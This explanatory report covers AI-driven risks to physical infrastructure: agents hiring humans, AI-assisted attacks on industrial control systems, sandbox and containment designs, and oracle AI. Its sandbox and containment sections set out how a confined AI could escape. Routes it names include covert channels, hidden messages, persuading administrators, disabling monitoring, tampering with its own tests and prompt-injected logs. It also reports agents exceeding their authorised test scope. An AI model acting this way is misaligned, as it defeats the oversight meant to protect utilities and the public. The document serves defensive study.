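An AI without a robot can hire a person to do physical work. On 20 February 2026, Mehta and Deshkumar collected all 303 public, active listings on RentAHuman.ai, a marketplace where AI agents can hire people (*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, 2026). Of these, 99 had come through channels meant for software. This does not prove that an AI acted alone, since a person can use the same channels. But the site marked all 99 as coming from a human, so workers had no reliable way to tell who was employing them.

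The median pay was $25 per worker. Some listings sought help with impersonation, account fraud or reconnaissance. However, people could do about 92 per cent of the tasks remotely, so only about 25 listings required someone to be in a particular place. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cautions against generalising from these measurements until other researchers have repeated them on more platforms.

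Mehta and Deshkumar found that seven simple screening rules would have flagged 52 listings with one false alarm. They wrote the rules after labelling the same listings, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones. Screening also works poorly when an employer divides a harmful job into innocent steps. One worker might photograph a gate, another buy a uniform and a third deliver a parcel, without any of them knowing about the others.

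Limits on robots don't prevent this, but they still leave an AI with human helpers, who work slowly, ask questions and may call the police. Lee imagines a more extreme arrangement in which people wear cameras and earpieces and follow an AI's instructions, though he hopes they wouldn't put up with it. Marketplaces could make it easier for workers to refuse by telling them when the client is an AI and naming a person responsible for the job.

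### Machines that do not look like robots

A chemical plant's controller opens valves and heats tanks, even though it has no arms or legs. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* therefore counts industrial control as a form of embodiment. Neither San Mateo's permits nor a ban on AGI in mobile robots would cover such a controller.

The omission also weakens the argument from dependence. Lee expects specialised machines bolted to the floor to do most of the work in many factories, because they are cheaper and more durable than humanoids. An AI that ran these machines could control much of the production it needed without humanoids, although people would still carry parts and make repairs.

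A better rule would cover any AI that can command actuators, and would be stricter where the possible damage is greater. A system that controls a reactor vessel needs far stronger limits than one that controls an office thermostat. The rule would also have to cover indirect commands, because an AI that writes a production schedule controls the plant's valves in practice if a conventional controller carries out the schedule automatically. Testing each schedule in a simulation of the plant, as *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* recommends for physical actions, would catch some dangerous instructions before they reached the equipment.

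### Robots that change with an update

A robot that passes inspection may be running a different model the next day. Vermeer and colleagues warn that a single software update could put millions of robots under an attacker's control. They suggest allowing updates only when a robot is at rest and wired to an authorised charging station. This would make it harder to hijack a moving robot by radio, but it would not stop a malicious update from the manufacturer. If the model runs in the manufacturer's data centre, engineers can replace it without updating the robot.

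Robots need some limits that no update can change. A separate speed limiter that accepts no remote commands, for example, would keep working after the robot's model changed. Inspectors should also treat a new general model as a new product.

Gruetzemacher's authorisation scheme could stop a fleet after a bad update. Suppose each robot needs a new permit every 24 hours and the permits expire at evenly spread times. If the authorities stop issuing them, half the fleet will stop within 12 hours and the rest within 24. Hourly permits would stop the whole fleet within an hour, but an hour-long network failure would also disable every properly working robot. Anyone who stole the key used to sign permits could keep hijacked robots running.

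A robot also needs a safe way to stop. For example, a drone whose permit expires in flight has to land, and a robot that is lifting a patient has to put the patient down. Vermeer and colleagues propose that a malfunctioning robot should avoid people first and critical infrastructure second, then move to a safe place to wait for repair.

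## How an excluded system could still reach infrastructure

A utility's restrictions on its own AI do not apply to models that other people run. An attacker could use one of those models to break into the utility's network. An agent with an unrelated task could also enter the network by exceeding its instructions.

### Attackers with their own models

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI can monitor how customers use their models, block harmful requests and ban abusive accounts. A developer loses these options once it publishes a model's weights, and users can then remove the safeguards.

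*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

The newest closed models may have a longer lead over open models. AISI cautions that its result cannot be used to predict whether open models will match the large improvement of April 2026, when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, a later model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, still trailed the leading US models by a wide margin, but its safeguards did not block offensive work. Developers' safeguards may therefore delay attackers by only months, while a utility can take years to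 replace vulnerable equipment.

An agent can also exceed its limits with no attacker involved. According to OpenAI, in July 2026 agents in an AISI test went outside the test's scope in 19 cases, although their instructions had specified which networks they could attack.

### How plants separate their equipment

Most plants divide their networks into zones, with firewalls controlling what passes between them. An intermediate zone often separates the office network from the control system, and it can hold the staging buffers that CISA recommends. Where it does separate them, an intruder who takes over an office computer has no direct connection to the machinery.

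A one-way gateway is stricter. It has a light transmitter on the plant side and a receiver on the office side, with no equipment for sending anything back. A software flaw can't reverse the flow of data, but the plant needs another route for updates and commands. Behind an air gap, staff carry updates in on laptops or USB drives.

Few plants are completely separated from outside networks. A turbine's manufacturer may need remote access to diagnose faults, and someone with a stolen login would get the same access. A small water company may connect a pump controller to the internet so that its only technician can check it from home. The experts interviewed for *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) still consider exposed equipment, weak passwords and poor network separation central problems.

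Cloud services create another gap. The Brighter Side of News' *Researchers discover a new cyber threat to water and energy networks* describes laboratory tests in which University of British Columbia researchers disrupted a simulated water plant by blocking some of its encrypted internet traffic. Pumping started about 15 minutes late in one test, although the researchers never entered the plant's network. The attack requires control of a router along the traffic's route, which is a substantial obstacle.

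Old equipment is also hard to separate or repair. John Strand, who owns a security firm, told The IT Nerd that operators cannot isolate some systems without causing serious operational problems (*New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, 2026). The trade magazine POWER reports that fixing a known flaw in a substation can take months or years because it may require a planned outage, the vendor's help and regulatory approval.

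### Stuxnet and the knowledge needed to do damage

The best-known attack across an air gap is Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010. It damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, whose control systems had no internet connection. Investigators believe it got in on removable media. Stuxnet changed the speed of the centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings, so the staff had little reason to intervene. Researchers estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges. Most experts attribute the attack to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially confirmed it.

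Stuxnet shows that an air gap can fail, but its creators also had to understand the plant in detail. Attackers without that knowledge often achieve little. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) gives the example of ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants. Its function for spreading by USB drive worked, but a programming error made it delete itself before it could do damage, and its sabotage function was unfinished.

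By contrast, an intruder at an Israeli food producer knew enough about refrigeration to destroy the compressors, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. A roundup by the security company Kaspersky covered about 40 industrial attacks from the second quarter of 2026, only a handful of which reached machinery. If such attacks are rare because few attackers have the engineering knowledge, AI could make them more common by supplying it.

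### AISI's simulated industrial network

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses. One range, "The Last Ones", represents a company's office network and takes 32 steps to complete. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Another, "Cooling Tower", is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

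| Model | Corporate range, 32 steps | Industrial range, 7 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, tested by April 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5, results from May 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
| Newer version of Mythos Preview, results from May 2026 | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* points out that the earlier Mythos Preview got stuck on the IT part of Cooling Tower, so its failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version was the first model to finish the range. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, so its true success rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

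Stronger models have come out since. In results published that July, Claude Opus 5 completed the corporate range in 8 of 10 attempts. *It was in the system card*, by onyxdigital, quotes these results from Anthropic's documentation.

The ranges are much easier targets than a well-defended plant. They are small and lack security tools, and the model starts with access to the network. Nobody is trying to stop the model, and it is not penalized for setting off alarms.

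The absence of alarms matters because a real attacker can try more than once. With a 30 per cent chance per attempt, five independent attempts would succeed at least once 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83 per cent of the time. They would also be cheap, since AISI puts the cost of a full-length range run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6. In a defended plant, a failed attempt may expose the attacker. If the operator catches a fraction *d* of failed attempts and then locks the attacker out permanently, the chance that the attacker ever succeeds is

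0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × *d*).

The system's overall chance of breaking in is 46 per cent if the operator catches half the failed attempts and 32 per cent if it catches nine in ten. Better detection alone can't push that chance below 30 per cent, because the first attempt has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding. The plant also has to be harder to break into. If its defences cut the success rate to 5 per cent per attempt and the operator still catches nine in ten failures, the overall chance falls to about 6 per cent.

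### A laboratory with real equipment

In October 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton published the results of tests on real industrial equipment. Its laboratory in Virginia imitated a factory, with hundreds of devices in separate corporate, intermediate and production zones. The company used two leading AI models, which it declined to name, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026). Operators told the models where the networks began and ended but gave them no technical documents about the equipment.

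The models achieved all eight objectives. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set in its lab* (2026) reports that in one test, a model got from the edge of the network to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In other tests, a model altered the operators' display or moved a robotic arm. One supervisory computer already had trusted connections to 14 industrial devices, so anyone who took it over could reach them all, and dividing the network into zones would give them little protection.

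Firewalls, network separation and security software slowed the models or blocked particular actions, and in one run a local control setting stopped a remote attempt to start a motor. But the models often found another way.

People approved every exploit and every action that could have a physical effect, and Booz Allen chose the objectives and the environment. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* rightly calls for independent replication. Booz Allen also sells cybersecurity services, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results. Still, 16 minutes is very little time when a plant's security staff might take days to notice an intruder.

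It is less clear how well the latest models perform against strong defences. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws across "many well-protected systems". *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI testing company Irregular, found that the model's observed abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Both could be right, since finding a flaw in a well-protected system is only part of a successful attack. In any case, few plants that rely on decades-old controllers are fully hardened.

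### AI in actual attacks

The clearest documented case is an attack on the water utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker broke into nine Mexican government bodies with help from Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. After the attacker got into the utility's office network, Claude identified a system connected to the water equipment as a potentially critical target and looked for a way in. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that the attempt failed and that the security firm Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had compromised the control systems. Dragos also found that the models greatly sped up the use of existing methods but did not produce a new kind of industrial attack.

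Other attacks did cause physical disruption. In the six months before October 2026, attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing flooding and loss of pressure. A British gas-turbine plant was also put out of action for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed these attacks to AI, so they show how exposed the equipment is, but not how much AI has added to the threat.

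Experiments by security firms suggest that human expertise still matters. Researchers at Forescout used AI to adapt an attack from one industrial controller to another. This took a lot of expert input, and computing for the final stage alone cost more than $500. When they tried to extend the attack, they permanently disabled the controller, according to TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT*. A criminal might prefer an easier target, but the computing cost would hardly deter a government.

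Frenos, another security firm, asked ten models to plan attacks on simulated water and power systems. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the best three produced workable plans in about 90 per cent of attempts, while the best open-weight model managed 36 per cent. But the top three achieved full success in only 18 to 32 per cent of attempts, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka saldırı planlarında başarılı hale geldi*. Some plans left out essential steps or assumed access that the attacker did not have. The 90 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of how often an attack would work.

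### Can existing defences stop a very capable AI?

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose that practical safeguards could work even against a superintelligence, though they do not claim that any defence would be perfect. They reason that even a superintelligence would have to obey the limits of computation, information theory and physics, and that engineers can base safeguards on those limits.

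In their example, two people exchange a message while an AI tries to read it. As the AI becomes more capable, they move their keys offline, shield their equipment against radio signals and adopt encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Finally they use a one-time pad, a truly random key that is as long as the message and used only once. Without the key, a coded three-letter word is equally likely to stand for any three-letter word, so greater intelligence wouldn't help the AI decode it.

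Security engineers already use all these measures, so many existing safeguards might also keep out a very capable AI. Critics reply that human attackers have already defeated several of these safeguards. Stuxnet crossed an air gap, and criminals who can't break encryption often trick someone into giving them access. Critics also doubt that the world could protect so many vulnerable systems before a superintelligence arrived.

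Vermeer and Heitzenrater would guard against trickery by requiring several people to authorise an action. If an AI had a 10 per cent chance of persuading each of three people independently, it would persuade all three only 0.1 per cent of the time, and anyone who refused might report it. But an AI that tried this at 1,000 utilities would succeed once on average. The three decisions may also not be independent, because one convincing false emergency could persuade everyone.

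The one-time pad example also favors the defenders, because they only have to keep a message secret. A power plant has to accept commands, measurements and updates, any of which might be false. The RAND hypothesis is more convincing for protective devices that need no outside instructions. A spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, whatever the plant's computers are doing. This kind of hardening also protects against any AI, including one whose owner ignores every restriction.

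AI agents could make it affordable to develop special protection for rare critical systems. Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security told Alspach that only a dozen copies of such a system might exist anywhere, too few to justify doing that work by hand. But attackers get the same advantage from AI, and they don't have to wait for a planned outage to use it.

### Running a plant by hand

If a utility's computers are compromised, a relief valve may prevent an explosion, but keeping the water flowing requires people who can operate the equipment manually. After the 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's grid cut off about 225,000 customers, crews travelled to substations and restored power within hours, largely by hand. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and the staff knew how to use them.

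Many operators could not run their systems manually for long. In a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, only 15 per cent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. The OT Cyber Coalition cited the survey in its November 2026 report.

Some of the other 85 per cent might still keep part of the service going after two days. The figure relies on respondents' own judgement, and people who have never tried running a plant by hand for two days may overestimate how well they would cope. Yet 48 hours is not a demanding standard, since the British gas-turbine plant was out of action for twice as long.

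Staffing is one likely reason. If a network has 60 substations that each need one person around the clock, 12-hour shifts require 120 qualified people every day. A company with 80 could cover only 40 substations, with nobody left to replace anyone who needed a day off.

The coalition wants the US to make resilience a central objective of its AI security policy and to provide more money for operators that can't afford basic protection. Strand agrees with the advice but thinks utilities needed it 15 or 20 years ago, and that such reports rarely offer a realistic way to carry it out with old equipment. Manual operation is one part of the advice that a utility can test without replacing anything. It could run a single substation or pumping station by hand for 48 hours over a weekend and see what goes wrong.

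## How a sandbox confines an AI system

A sandbox limits what a program running inside it can reach. It uses many of the same tools, such as firewalls, that a plant uses to keep intruders away from its equipment.

### Other things called a sandbox

AI researchers and regulators also use the word "sandbox" for test environments that may not confine anything. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) distinguishes these environments by the evidence each can provide. A simulator is an artificial world, such as a computer model of the grid. A digital twin is a model that receives live data from a real plant. A regulatory sandbox is a limited trial supervised by an authority, and taking part in one doesn't show that a product is technically safe.

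Suppose a utility tests its AI assistant on a simulated grid, using a computer with an open internet connection. The assistant can't black out a real city through the simulator, but it can still contact anything online. A digital twin, which is a simulation fed live data from the real plant, may add a risk because the data link is another possible route into the plant.

Engineers often start with a simulation and attach real equipment later. A delayed command only spoils the simulation at first, but once equipment is attached, it can move a machine. Singh and colleagues therefore want physical stops that work independently of the AI's software, because a stop signal is useless if it has to wait in the same blocked queue as other commands.

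They also propose that a claim about a deployed system can be no stronger than the weakest evidence it depends on. If a utility's assistant has never left its sandbox, but the simulated grid has never had a storm, the utility has some evidence that the sandbox works but none that the assistant's storm advice is good.

### Building the barrier

The lightest layer restricts a single running program. The operating system refuses most of the program's requests, such as opening a file outside one folder or starting a network connection. On a control-room computer, this would protect the operators' saved passwords and the settings of other software. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced such a sandbox for the coding agent Claude Code, explains why the restrictions must cover both files and the network. Without network restrictions, an agent could send out any secret it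 can read. If only the network were restricted, it could use its file access to break out of the sandbox and reach the network anyway.

A container gives the program its own set of files, processes and network connections. However, all the containers on a machine share the kernel, the core of the operating system, and a flaw there could expose the whole machine. A virtual machine imitates an entire computer, including the kernel, and software called a hypervisor isolates it from the rest of the real machine. Hypervisors have flaws too. When Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of security flaws for their 2017 guidelines, they found critical ones from the previous two years in every major virtualisation and sandboxing product they looked at.

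Virtual machines on one computer also share its processor and memory, which can leak information between them. If the assistant runs alone on a computer, a flaw in the hypervisor exposes no other program, and staff can cut the power without stopping anything else.

None of this stops data from leaving if the computer has an open internet connection. The usual remedy is a list of approved destinations and a proxy, a relay outside the sandbox that all traffic has to go through. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a manual page for its coding agent Codex, describes rules of this kind, under which an agent with an empty list can't contact anything and a ban on a destination always overrides a permission. But the list identifies destinations by domain name, and whoever controls a name can change the address it leads to. Codex checks for this, though OpenAI concedes that the check only reduces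 the risk. An approved destination can also pass data on to someone else. Anthropic warns in its documentation that any outbound access can leak whatever the agent can read.

A one-way link from the plant prevents the assistant from sending commands to the plant, but the assistant could still contact the internet through another connection. If the one-way link is the assistant's only connection, it can't send data anywhere, and an operator has to read its plans from a screen attached to the machine.

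An air gap also removes the link, so the assistant may be using figures that are hours old. Babcock and colleagues point out that an air gap also does not protect the equipment behind it. An AI could still tamper with the test meant to assess it, disable the monitoring software, or alter the hardware so that its changes survive a restart. A laboratory therefore needs the lighter layers inside the air gap.

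Somebody eventually reads the AI's output, whatever barrier confines it. The utility could require the assistant to give numbered switching steps in a fixed format and have a simple program reject anything else. This leaves little room for persuasive text, although people disagree about how well human overseers could resist persuasion by a very capable AI. Babcock and colleagues would let only a few carefully trained people interact directly with an advanced AI. They worry that a message could still reach somebody untrained, who might not realise that plugging in a cable could release the system.

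### Every effect needs a checkpoint

All these layers require every effect the program has on the outside to pass through a point where something checks it. Security engineers call this complete mediation. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI agents. If an agent can reach an unrestricted command line, a helper program outside the sandbox, or an unfiltered channel, the sandbox no longer gives complete protection.

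One study examined four widely used personal agents that users can extend with outside add-ons. IronClaw, which makes security a main aim, confines tools it calls directly but not tools that come through an external server. NemoClaw covers more because it puts the whole agent in a sandbox, but an add-on can still replace a trusted tool with a compromised one.

All four agents also mix trusted instructions with outside data in their working context. A web page that one tool fetches can therefore influence how the agent uses the next tool. A checkpoint at the edge of the sandbox might let the resulting request through because it looks normal on its own. Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each tool only the data it needs, much as an operating system gives each program its own memory.

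Claude Code's built-in sandbox has a similar gap. It covers the commands that the agent runs, but not the agent's file-editing tools or its connectors to other services. Anthropic therefore tells users who leave the agent unattended without approval prompts to run the whole program inside a sandbox. Even then, if a confined session can write to certain configuration files, it can leave instructions that run without any sandbox the next time the user starts the program.

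### Lampson's confinement problem

Some effects are easy to overlook because nobody thinks of them as communication. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. The customer can see the program's mistakes in the results, but may never find out if it leaks the data to the program's owner.

Total isolation would prevent leaks by forbidding the program to call any other program. Lampson considered this impractical because it would rule out even ordinary requests to the operating system. He would let a confined program call others if they are also confined or the customer trusts them. The confined program must also keep nothing between calls, or it could store one customer's data and pass it to the program's owner the next time the owner runs it. This requirement is awkward for AI agents, many of which keep notes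 between sessions to improve their work.

Lampson divided the possible leaks into three kinds. Storage channels are places where one program can write and another can read, such as a shared file. Legitimate channels carry information that somebody is supposed to receive, such as the bill for using the program, whose amount could encode a few bits of the customer's data. Covert channels are routes that nobody intended for communication. For example, a program that alternates between heavy and light computation affects the speed of the whole computer, and another program could detect the pattern.

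An AI might send information out of its sandbox by varying how much electricity it uses or by hiding a message in an image, according to Babcock and colleagues. An air gap does not stop either method, because a meter would still record the electricity use and a person would still carry the image out.

Lampson thought it possible to block such channels, but he doubted that anyone could find them all by a rigorous method, even in a moderately complex system. His principle was to let the customer decide what the program puts into them. The bill would work like a purchase order, in which the buyer states the price and the seller can refuse the job. To control the load on the computer, the operating system might have to slow the program down or add meaningless work, which wastes capacity. Accepting some leakage and limiting its rate would waste less.

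### What fits through a narrow channel

A limit on the rate protects large secrets much better than small ones. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so 20 such answers carry at most 20 bits. That is enough to pick out one of 2²⁰, or about a million, messages agreed in advance. A model with one trillion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 8 trillion bits, while the 15-character command "open breaker 12" takes up 120. Dividing each size by the speed of the channel gives the time needed to send it:

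| Speed of the channel | The whole model | "open breaker 12" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | Far less than a millisecond |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | About a tenth of a millisecond |
| 1 bit per second | About 250,000 years | 2 minutes |

If a data centre limits outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, stealing a one-terabyte model would take about three months, which gives staff time to notice. The limit has to cover all connections together, because 100 connections at that speed could carry the model out in less than a day. A thief willing to accept a less precise copy, at 4 bits per parameter instead of 8, would need half the time. A busy commercial service can't set the limit very low, because its answers to customers go out through the same connections.

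Limiting how much an AI system can output doesn't prevent a short harmful message. If an operator asks whether line C is back in service and acts on a false "yes", that one-bit answer is enough to overload line B. The utility has to check the answer against live measurements, because narrowing the channel further wouldn't help.

### The 2017 containment guidelines

Babcock and colleagues wrote for laboratories that might one day test an AI at least as capable as a person. They sorted containment measures by how much each would hinder researchers, because they expected researchers to reject anything too inconvenient.

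Light containment includes firewalls, virtual machines and software sandboxes. It suits a team that doesn't expect a breakthrough but wants to notice one before the AI gets out. Medium containment may raise costs modestly, as long as they stay within the same order of magnitude. It can include specialised hardware, independent supervisors who practise with drills, and measures to stop the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs.

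Heavy containment is meant for a superintelligence. A laboratory might limit the AI to a few yes-or-no answers and shuffle them before anyone reads them, or run the whole AI in encrypted form. Babcock and colleagues thought that a developer in a competitive race would fall behind if it used these measures.

Their architecture combines different kinds of mechanisms, so that an AI that gets through one meets another with different weaknesses. Two layers of the same kind add less protection because they tend to share limitations. Tripwires in the outer layers monitor for attempts to break through and shut the AI down. Without tripwires, the AI could make a little progress with each attempt and build on it in the next.

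A technical tripwire reacts to something a computer can detect without interpreting the AI's thinking, such as a change in the AI's code. A semantic tripwire reacts to the content of the AI's plans, such as an intention to deceive its developers. Designing semantic tripwires did not seem feasible in 2017, because researchers didn't yet know how such an AI would think. Researchers might also switch off any tripwire that raises too many false alarms.

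The guidelines also recommend hiding information from the AI, including manuals for its container and personal details about the staff. This advice suits today's large language models poorly. Babcock and colleagues assumed that researchers would control everything the AI learned from, but these models have learned from much of the public internet, including books on psychology and computer security.

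Their worry about hardware remains more relevant. Large AI models run on many computers at once and rely on graphics processors (GPUs), whose control software needs deep access to the machine. Developers had not designed the existing sandboxing tools for either, so a laboratory would have to adapt them very carefully.

### Guillotine

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes new hardware for confining an AI model. An ordinary hypervisor shares a processor with the programs it supervises, and this sharing can leave traces that those programs could find. Guillotine would run the model and the hypervisor on separate processor cores. The model's cores would have no physical connection to the hypervisor's memory, but the hypervisor's cores could pause the model, inspect and change its memory, or cut its power.

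The model would reach everything else through monitored ports. To read a database, for example, it would write a request in a shared area of memory. A hypervisor core would examine the request, carry it out if it was reasonable, and leave the result in the same area. Even requests to use the GPUs, which do most of a model's calculations, would go through this process. The hypervisor would also prevent the model from adding executable code while running, so the model could not use new code to improve itself.

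A separate detector would look for misbehaviour, and the system could then move to one of five stricter levels:

- **Probation** limits what the model can receive or send, or adds logging.
- **Severed** closes every port but leaves the model's cores on so that the hypervisor can examine them.
- **Offline** turns off the power and disconnects the cables.
- **Decapitation** damages the cables, so that somebody has to replace them before the model can run again.
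- **Immolation** destroys the equipment, for example by fire or flooding.

Seven administrators would control these levels. Any three could make the isolation stricter, but relaxing it would take five. An AI would therefore have to win over five of them to free itself or to stop the others from tightening its restrictions. But three mistaken or malicious administrators could have the equipment destroyed. If the control console and the hypervisor lost contact, the system would go offline automatically, so a utility that relied on it would need another way to run the grid.

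Laws would have to require dangerous models to run on the Guillotine hypervisor, with inspectors checking the hardware in person. Guillotine would also identify itself to other computers and refuse connections from other Guillotine systems, to stop models from improving one another.

*Guillotine* presents no prototype or measurements, so it is unknown how much the constant checking would slow a model down. Mickens and colleagues accept that the system would cost more to operate and suggest that the law reduce the liability of companies that use it. The hardware makes the checks harder to tamper with, but they leave the design of the detector to others. At the standard level, the model may send any output through a monitored port, so a short harmful message would get out unless the detector recognised it.

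### What restrictions cost a coding agent

Coding agents are a good place to see the cost of isolation, because they do much of their work by running commands on a user's computer. OpenAI offers Codex users several levels of access:

| Access | What Codex can do | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Read files and answer questions | Edits and tests, unless the user approves them |
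| Project folder, no network | Edit files and run commands there | Downloads, and changes elsewhere, unless the user approves them |
| Project folder and approved sites | Also use the listed sites | Other sites, and the time needed to maintain the list |
| Full access | Anything the user's account allows | The protection of the sandbox |

The second row is the usual default, but most software depends on code that the agent would have to download. The cloud version of Codex therefore splits the job into two phases. The setup phase has internet access and any passwords it needs to install the software. The system then removes the passwords and disconnects the network before the agent starts work. If the agent later needs another package, it can't just download it.

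For web searches, Codex normally uses OpenAI's stored index of results instead of live pages. This makes the agent less likely to read a page written to manipulate it, but the stored information may be out of date.

Running an agent without a sandbox also causes problems. *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, by OpenAI engineer David Wiesen, describes the early Windows version of Codex, which had no sandbox. Users had to either approve nearly every command, even those that only read files, or let the agent run everything without restrictions. A sandbox lets the agent work within limits without constant approval, because harmless mistakes inside it don't need anyone's attention.

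Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut permission requests by 84 per cent in its own use of Claude Code. People who face constant requests tend to click "approve" without reading, so the drop suggests that isolation can make human approval more careful. A developer who spends 20 minutes a day on requests would have 75 seconds for each of 16 requests, compared with 12 seconds for each of 100. The 84 per cent figure comes from the company that makes the product and doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped.

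Companies still make exceptions to save time. In May, OpenAI (2026) described how its own staff use Codex. The company lets Codex connect to expected destinations, blocks others, such as a public site for posting text, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. But some common commands can run outside the sandbox without approval, including ones that only display information about code. A second AI agent also approves low-risk requests to cross the sandbox boundary. Staff therefore have far fewer requests to approve, but control of the boundary depends partly on another model's judgement.

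Layers can also interfere with one another. Codex's own sandbox may not work inside a container, because the container blocks operating-system features that the sandbox needs. In that case, OpenAI suggests turning off the inner sandbox and relying on the container, so a user who adds a container for extra safety may end up with no more layers than before.

Most of these sandboxes confine the agent's commands, while the model itself runs outside them. Claude Code sends the prompts and files it reads to Anthropic or another provider, with or without a sandbox. An air gap would block this transfer, so most air-gapped sites would have to run an open-weight model on their own machines, even though the best closed models are more capable.

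## Useful work for a confined system

A company will accept a sandbox only if the AI inside it can still do work worth paying for. The best candidates are tasks where mistakes would do little harm, so a company can assign them to an AI it doesn't trust.

### A test for low-stakes tasks

A task is low-stakes if its worst plausible error is small and reversible, people will notice the error before it does lasting harm, and errors do not add up over many uses. People easily forget the last condition because they tend to judge a task by a single use.

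Using an AI to summarise maintenance logs can lead to equipment damage, even though the original entries are still there. Suppose the AI leaves out an important entry once in 500 summaries, and a utility produces 40 summaries a day. That makes 14,600 summaries and about 29 omissions a year. If one omission in 100 hides a fault that later destroys a transformer, the utility will lose a transformer every three or four years on average.

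Consistent omissions are worse than random ones. Technicians often record early signs of trouble informally, such as "slight smell of oil", and a model that ignores such remarks will ignore them for every transformer the company owns. The log is also open to prompt injection. A contractor could add a line telling the model not to mention a botched repair. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which adaptive attacks of this kind got past eight defences about half the time.

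The task passes the test if the summaries only help technicians decide what to read first, and inspections still follow the calendar. It fails if the utility cancels inspections because a summary mentions no problem. Spot checks help but take time. By the rule of three, the utility would have to check about 1,500 summaries without finding an omission to show that the omission rate is below one in 500, which would take about a year at four checks a day.

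Code that will later run a substation is low-stakes while it stays in the sandbox, because engineers can delete it. Once installed, the same code can open circuit breakers, so the utility has to judge the stakes by how it will use the code. Months of normal operation might not reveal a mistake that has no effect until two rare faults coincide. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes a gate for changes by AI agents to cloud infrastructure. The gate can ensure that every change goes through the approval procedure, but the judgement that a change is safe remains probabilistic.

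Security testing is the hardest case. An AI that attacks a copy of the utility's network can do little damage if the copy has no connection to real systems, but several tests in 2026 did have one and caused real breaches. The results are also dangerous, because a working attack on a protection relay helps the utility repair the relay but would help anyone who stole it just as much, and nobody can reverse a leak. Security testing can be well worth doing, but it needs the precautions of a high-stakes task.

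### An AI that only answers questions

An oracle AI would only answer questions. According to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, Bostrom was the first to suggest the name. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines ways to control a superintelligent oracle, including physical containment and choosing which questions are safe to ask. It finds considerable challenges even in this narrow approach.

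The idea is attractive because people still make every decision. They can ask for reasons, put the same question to another system or ignore the answer.

The main objection is that an oracle can still affect the world through the people who follow its answers. If operators ask how to restore power to a city and receive a plan with 200 switching steps, they may not have time to work out why step 140 is there. If they carry out the plan anyway, the oracle in effect controls the breakers.

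An oracle might cause harm even if its only goal were accuracy. Suppose someone asks whether a bank will fail this week, and the bank's customers will believe the answer. If the oracle predicts failure, they withdraw their money and the bank fails; if it predicts survival, they leave their money in and the bank survives. Either prediction would be accurate, so the oracle's goal gives it no reason to choose the harmless one.

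Utility indifference, which LessWrong lists among the topics of the 2012 paper, means designing an AI's goals so that it gains nothing by influencing a particular event. Similarly, developers could score an oracle only on predictions that nobody reads until the outcome is known, so that it would have no incentive to make its predictions come true. But the developers would have to be sure that the oracle had adopted this goal, and confinement was supposed to make that alignment problem less urgent.

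The objection is much weaker when people can check an answer without trusting its source. For example, if they ask an oracle for two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 and it answers 83 and 97, they can check by multiplying them. They have no comparable way to check an oracle's advice on how to run a country.

### Answers that a machine can check

Some tasks are hard to do but easy to check. A utility might need a repair schedule for 60 power lines that never takes both of a hospital's lines out of service at once. Finding one may take a lot of computing, but a short program can check each day of the finished schedule against that rule. This check would not show whether the schedule is the cheapest one.

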